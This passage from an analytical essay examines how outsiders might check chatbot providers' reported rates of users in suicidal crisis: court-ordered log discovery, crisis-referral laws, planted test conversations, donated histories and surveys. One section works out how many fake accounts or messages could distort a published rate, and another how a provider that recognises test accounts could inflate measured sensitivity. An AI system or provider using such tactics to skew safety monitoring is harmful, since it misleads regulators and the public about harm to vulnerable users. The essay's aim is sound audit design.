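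A court can compel a company to disclose much more. The New York Times and other publishers want ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduces their articles. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, then resisted handing those over too. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to produce them. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the protections the court relied on: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order.

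Twenty million conversations would be a very good sample for estimating the rate of a rare behaviour, because at a prevalence of 0.15% they would contain 30,000 cases. But the history of this sample shows that many things can go wrong between an order and a usable dataset.

The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations originally selected. Roughly half of those had disappeared through continuing deletions, and a "processing error" accounts for most of the others. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the order also excluded temporary and deleted chats from the start. The data arrived in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. The judge estimated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026.

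The replacements could affect a prevalence estimate more than the redactions. Suppose users delete 5% of the chosen conversations, these are five times as likely as the rest to involve suicidal intent, and conversations like the rest replace them. A true rate of 0.18% would then appear as 0.15%. A researcher who received the final 20 million conversations without a record of the replacements would see a large and apparently random sample.

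OpenAI disputes the publishers' account. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), OpenAI says it has complied with the order to hand over the logs, and it told the court in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history". The judge does not seem to have ruled on the publishers' request for penalties. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported in March that the court had ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs.

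Unlike the other arrangements, a lawsuit lets a hostile party question employees under oath. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI claimed for two years that it had no practical way to search its logs, and that a witness then admitted in a second deposition that the company had long ago built a de-identified set of 78 million conversations. If that account is accurate, no audit of published figures would have revealed the dataset.

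The case offers little as a model for measuring mental health, though. The users never agreed to have their chats shared, and removing names doesn't make such text anonymous. The access controls are meant to limit the publishers to material relevant to their copyright claims, so researchers can't use the data to study suicide.

### Laws that ask for crisis figures

At least one law, California's SB 243 as signed in October 2025, will require operators of "companion chatbots" to report to the state each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. The state will publish the data. It is debatable how far the law covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT, because it defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs.

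A count of referrals can't measure prevalence, because it has no denominator and depends on what the chatbot does as much as on what users say. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at pointing people to help. If a company improved its chatbot so that it referred 90% of users in crisis instead of 30%, its reported count would triple with no change in its users. Anyone who read the count as a measure of harm would wrongly conclude that the product had become three times as dangerous.

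Outsiders can test referrals because they appear on the screen. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a summary by the maker of a mental health app, mentions a consumer health chatbot that showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. Testing the label that a provider's classifier gives a conversation takes more cooperation, because outsiders can't see it.

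### Planted test conversations

An outside party can measure a classifier's sensitivity by planting conversations whose correct label it knows. Clinicians write 200 scripts that clearly meet the published definition, and testers type them into the chatbot from ordinary accounts during the week the provider is measuring. After the provider has labelled its traffic and committed to the labels, the testers reveal which accounts were theirs, and the provider opens the labels for those accounts. If the provider learned the accounts before committing, it could correct their labels before showing them.

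If the classifier flagged 150 of the 200, its estimated sensitivity is 75%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.06

or 6 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to be useful. For the classifier in the running example, with an apparent rate of 0.22% and a specificity of 99.9%, any sensitivity between 69% and 81% gives a corrected prevalence between about 0.15% and 0.17%.

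The margin is valid only if the 200 tests are independent. If the testers run 20 scripts ten times each, with small changes, the classifier will tend to catch all ten versions of a script or miss all ten, and in the worst case the margin grows to about 19 points.

A worse problem is that scripted cases may be easier to detect than real ones. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of people who state a plan outright and 30% of those who only hint at one. If real cases are split equally between the two, its sensitivity is 60%, but if three-quarters of the scripts are explicit, the test will give 75%. Clinicians who write scripts from a definition will probably favour explicit statements, and writing more scripts the same way won't correct for that. Testers should report the result for each type separately, so that others can reweight them for a different mix of cases.

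The provider must also be unable to recognise the test accounts. Suppose its classifier catches half of all real cases, but the provider identifies half of the test accounts and flags them all. The test would then give a detection rate of 50% × 100% + 50% × 50% = 75%. If the classifier correctly flagged 750 real users, the provider would estimate 1,000 cases when there were 1,500.

Careless testers would not be hard to recognise. Two hundred new accounts that share a payment card or network address, have no history and talk only about suicide would stand out, even to an ordinary bot filter that nobody designed to catch testers. Good test accounts need months of ordinary chats about recipes, homework and email drafts, from different devices and places. They are slow to build, and each becomes much less useful once the testers have revealed it.

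Sampling creates another obstacle. If the provider labels a random million of its 800 million weekly users, each test account has a one in 800 chance of selection. With 200 test accounts, there is a 78% chance that the sample contains none of them. The testers would need about 160,000 accounts to get 200 into the sample. It is far more practical for the testers to hide their 200 accounts in a list with, say, 2,000 volunteers, and for the provider to label accounts from that list in addition to its random sample.

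Testers can learn little about specificity from planted conversations. If they planted 200 harmless conversations and the classifier flagged none, the false-flag rate could still be 1.5%, ten times the prevalence. Estimating a specificity of 99.9% precisely takes around 100,000 non-cases, more than anyone will script. Harmless scripts are still useful for finding *kinds* of mistake, such as flagging song lyrics or a scene from a crime novel. They can't show how much each kind adds to the false-flag rate, because that depends on how often such material appears in real chats.

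The technique also helps check whether the logs are complete, which most others fail to do. Testers can hold some conversations in temporary mode, delete others, and opt out of training for a third set, then check which ones reach the logs. With thirty conversations of each kind, they would quickly find an undisclosed exclusion.

A test that includes a realistic fake threat to harm someone would take up time that OpenAI's human reviewers need for real threats. Testers should probably avoid that subject, or tell someone at the company who is not on the measurement team about the test beforehand.

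### Planting conversations to change a rate

Anyone who can plant conversations to test a rate can also use them to change it. Raising OpenAI's 0.15% rate, which represented 1.2 million users, by a tenth would take about 120,000 accounts that each have one suitable conversation a week. That would be a serious operation, but a state or a large network of automated accounts could conceivably manage it. In a country with two million users and 3,000 cases, the same proportional increase would take only 300 accounts.

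A rate per message is much easier to manipulate than a rate per user, because one account can send many messages. At 2.6 billion messages a day, OpenAI's figure of 0.05% is roughly 9 million messages a week. Raising that by a tenth would take about 900,000 more such messages a week, which 1,000 accounts could send at 130 a day each. A provider worried about manipulation should therefore prefer to count users.

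Anthropic treats planting conversations to distort results as a research integrity issue and thinks it impractical for the same reasons it gives for attacks on privacy, but those reasons are weaker here. Random sampling protects an individual's privacy, but it doesn't stop planted conversations from changing a rate, because on average they make up the same share of the sample as of all traffic. Keeping the study period secret helps with a one-off study but not with a figure that a company publishes every week. Human reviewers who check cluster descriptions for private details would have no reason to object to a description of ordinary-looking distress.

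The natural defence is to count only established accounts whose activity looks human. This would also exclude genuine new users and any testers' accounts that didn't imitate established human users very closely.

### Donated histories and surveys

Users can export their ChatGPT histories and give them to researchers with permission to read the text. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* collected exports this way, with questionnaire answers from 766 people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* studied the logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically.

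Neither could confirm or refute a figure like 0.15%. At that rate, 766 people would include about one case in a given week. To measure the rate to within 0.05 percentage points, researchers would need around 23,000 donors, selected at random from users.

People who donate their chats are almost certainly not representative of all users. If people in crisis are half as willing to donate as everyone else, a true rate of 0.15% will look like 0.075%. If they are five times as willing, perhaps because they want others to learn from what happened to them, it will look like almost 0.75%. Willingness alone can move the estimate tenfold, and one can argue for either direction. The 19 people in the study of delusions are an extreme case, since the study selected them because they had been harmed. Exports also lack anything the user deleted.

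Donated histories are much better for checking a classifier than for checking a rate. If donors supply 200,000 conversations and the provider has published its classifier's instructions and the model it used, researchers can run the same classifier and read only the conversations it flags. For a rare behaviour, this is enough to estimate specificity, because the classifier misses too few cases to affect the number of non-cases. At 99.9% specificity, researchers would find about 200 false flags and could estimate the false-flag rate as 0.10%, give or take about 0.014 percentage points if the errors are independent. In practice errors will cluster, since one donor who writes thrillers could produce dozens, so many donors with short histories are more useful than a few with long ones. The result applies to donors' conversations, but these are ordinary private use, so they match the provider's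 traffic more closely than WildChat does.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate this way, since someone would have to find the cases the classifier missed. Asking donors directly could help. If a donor says they told the chatbot about a suicide plan in March, they can point to the conversation, and the researchers can check whether the classifier flagged it. The depression study couldn't have done this with its questionnaire alone, because the PHQ-8 omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts.

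Surveys alone are too noisy to measure a rate of 0.15%, however the question is phrased. They are better suited to questions about gaps in the logs, where the answers are not rare. Researchers could ask people who have talked to a chatbot about their mental health whether they deleted the conversation or used a temporary mode. A survey of US adults found that 24% had talked to a chatbot about their mental health. At that rate, 480 of 2,000 respondents could answer the question. If 30% of them said yes, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way. Some would misremember, and people who hide their chats may also avoid surveys. Still, an outsider could get this estimate without the provider's help, and it would give a first idea of how much a figure based on stored logs leaves out.
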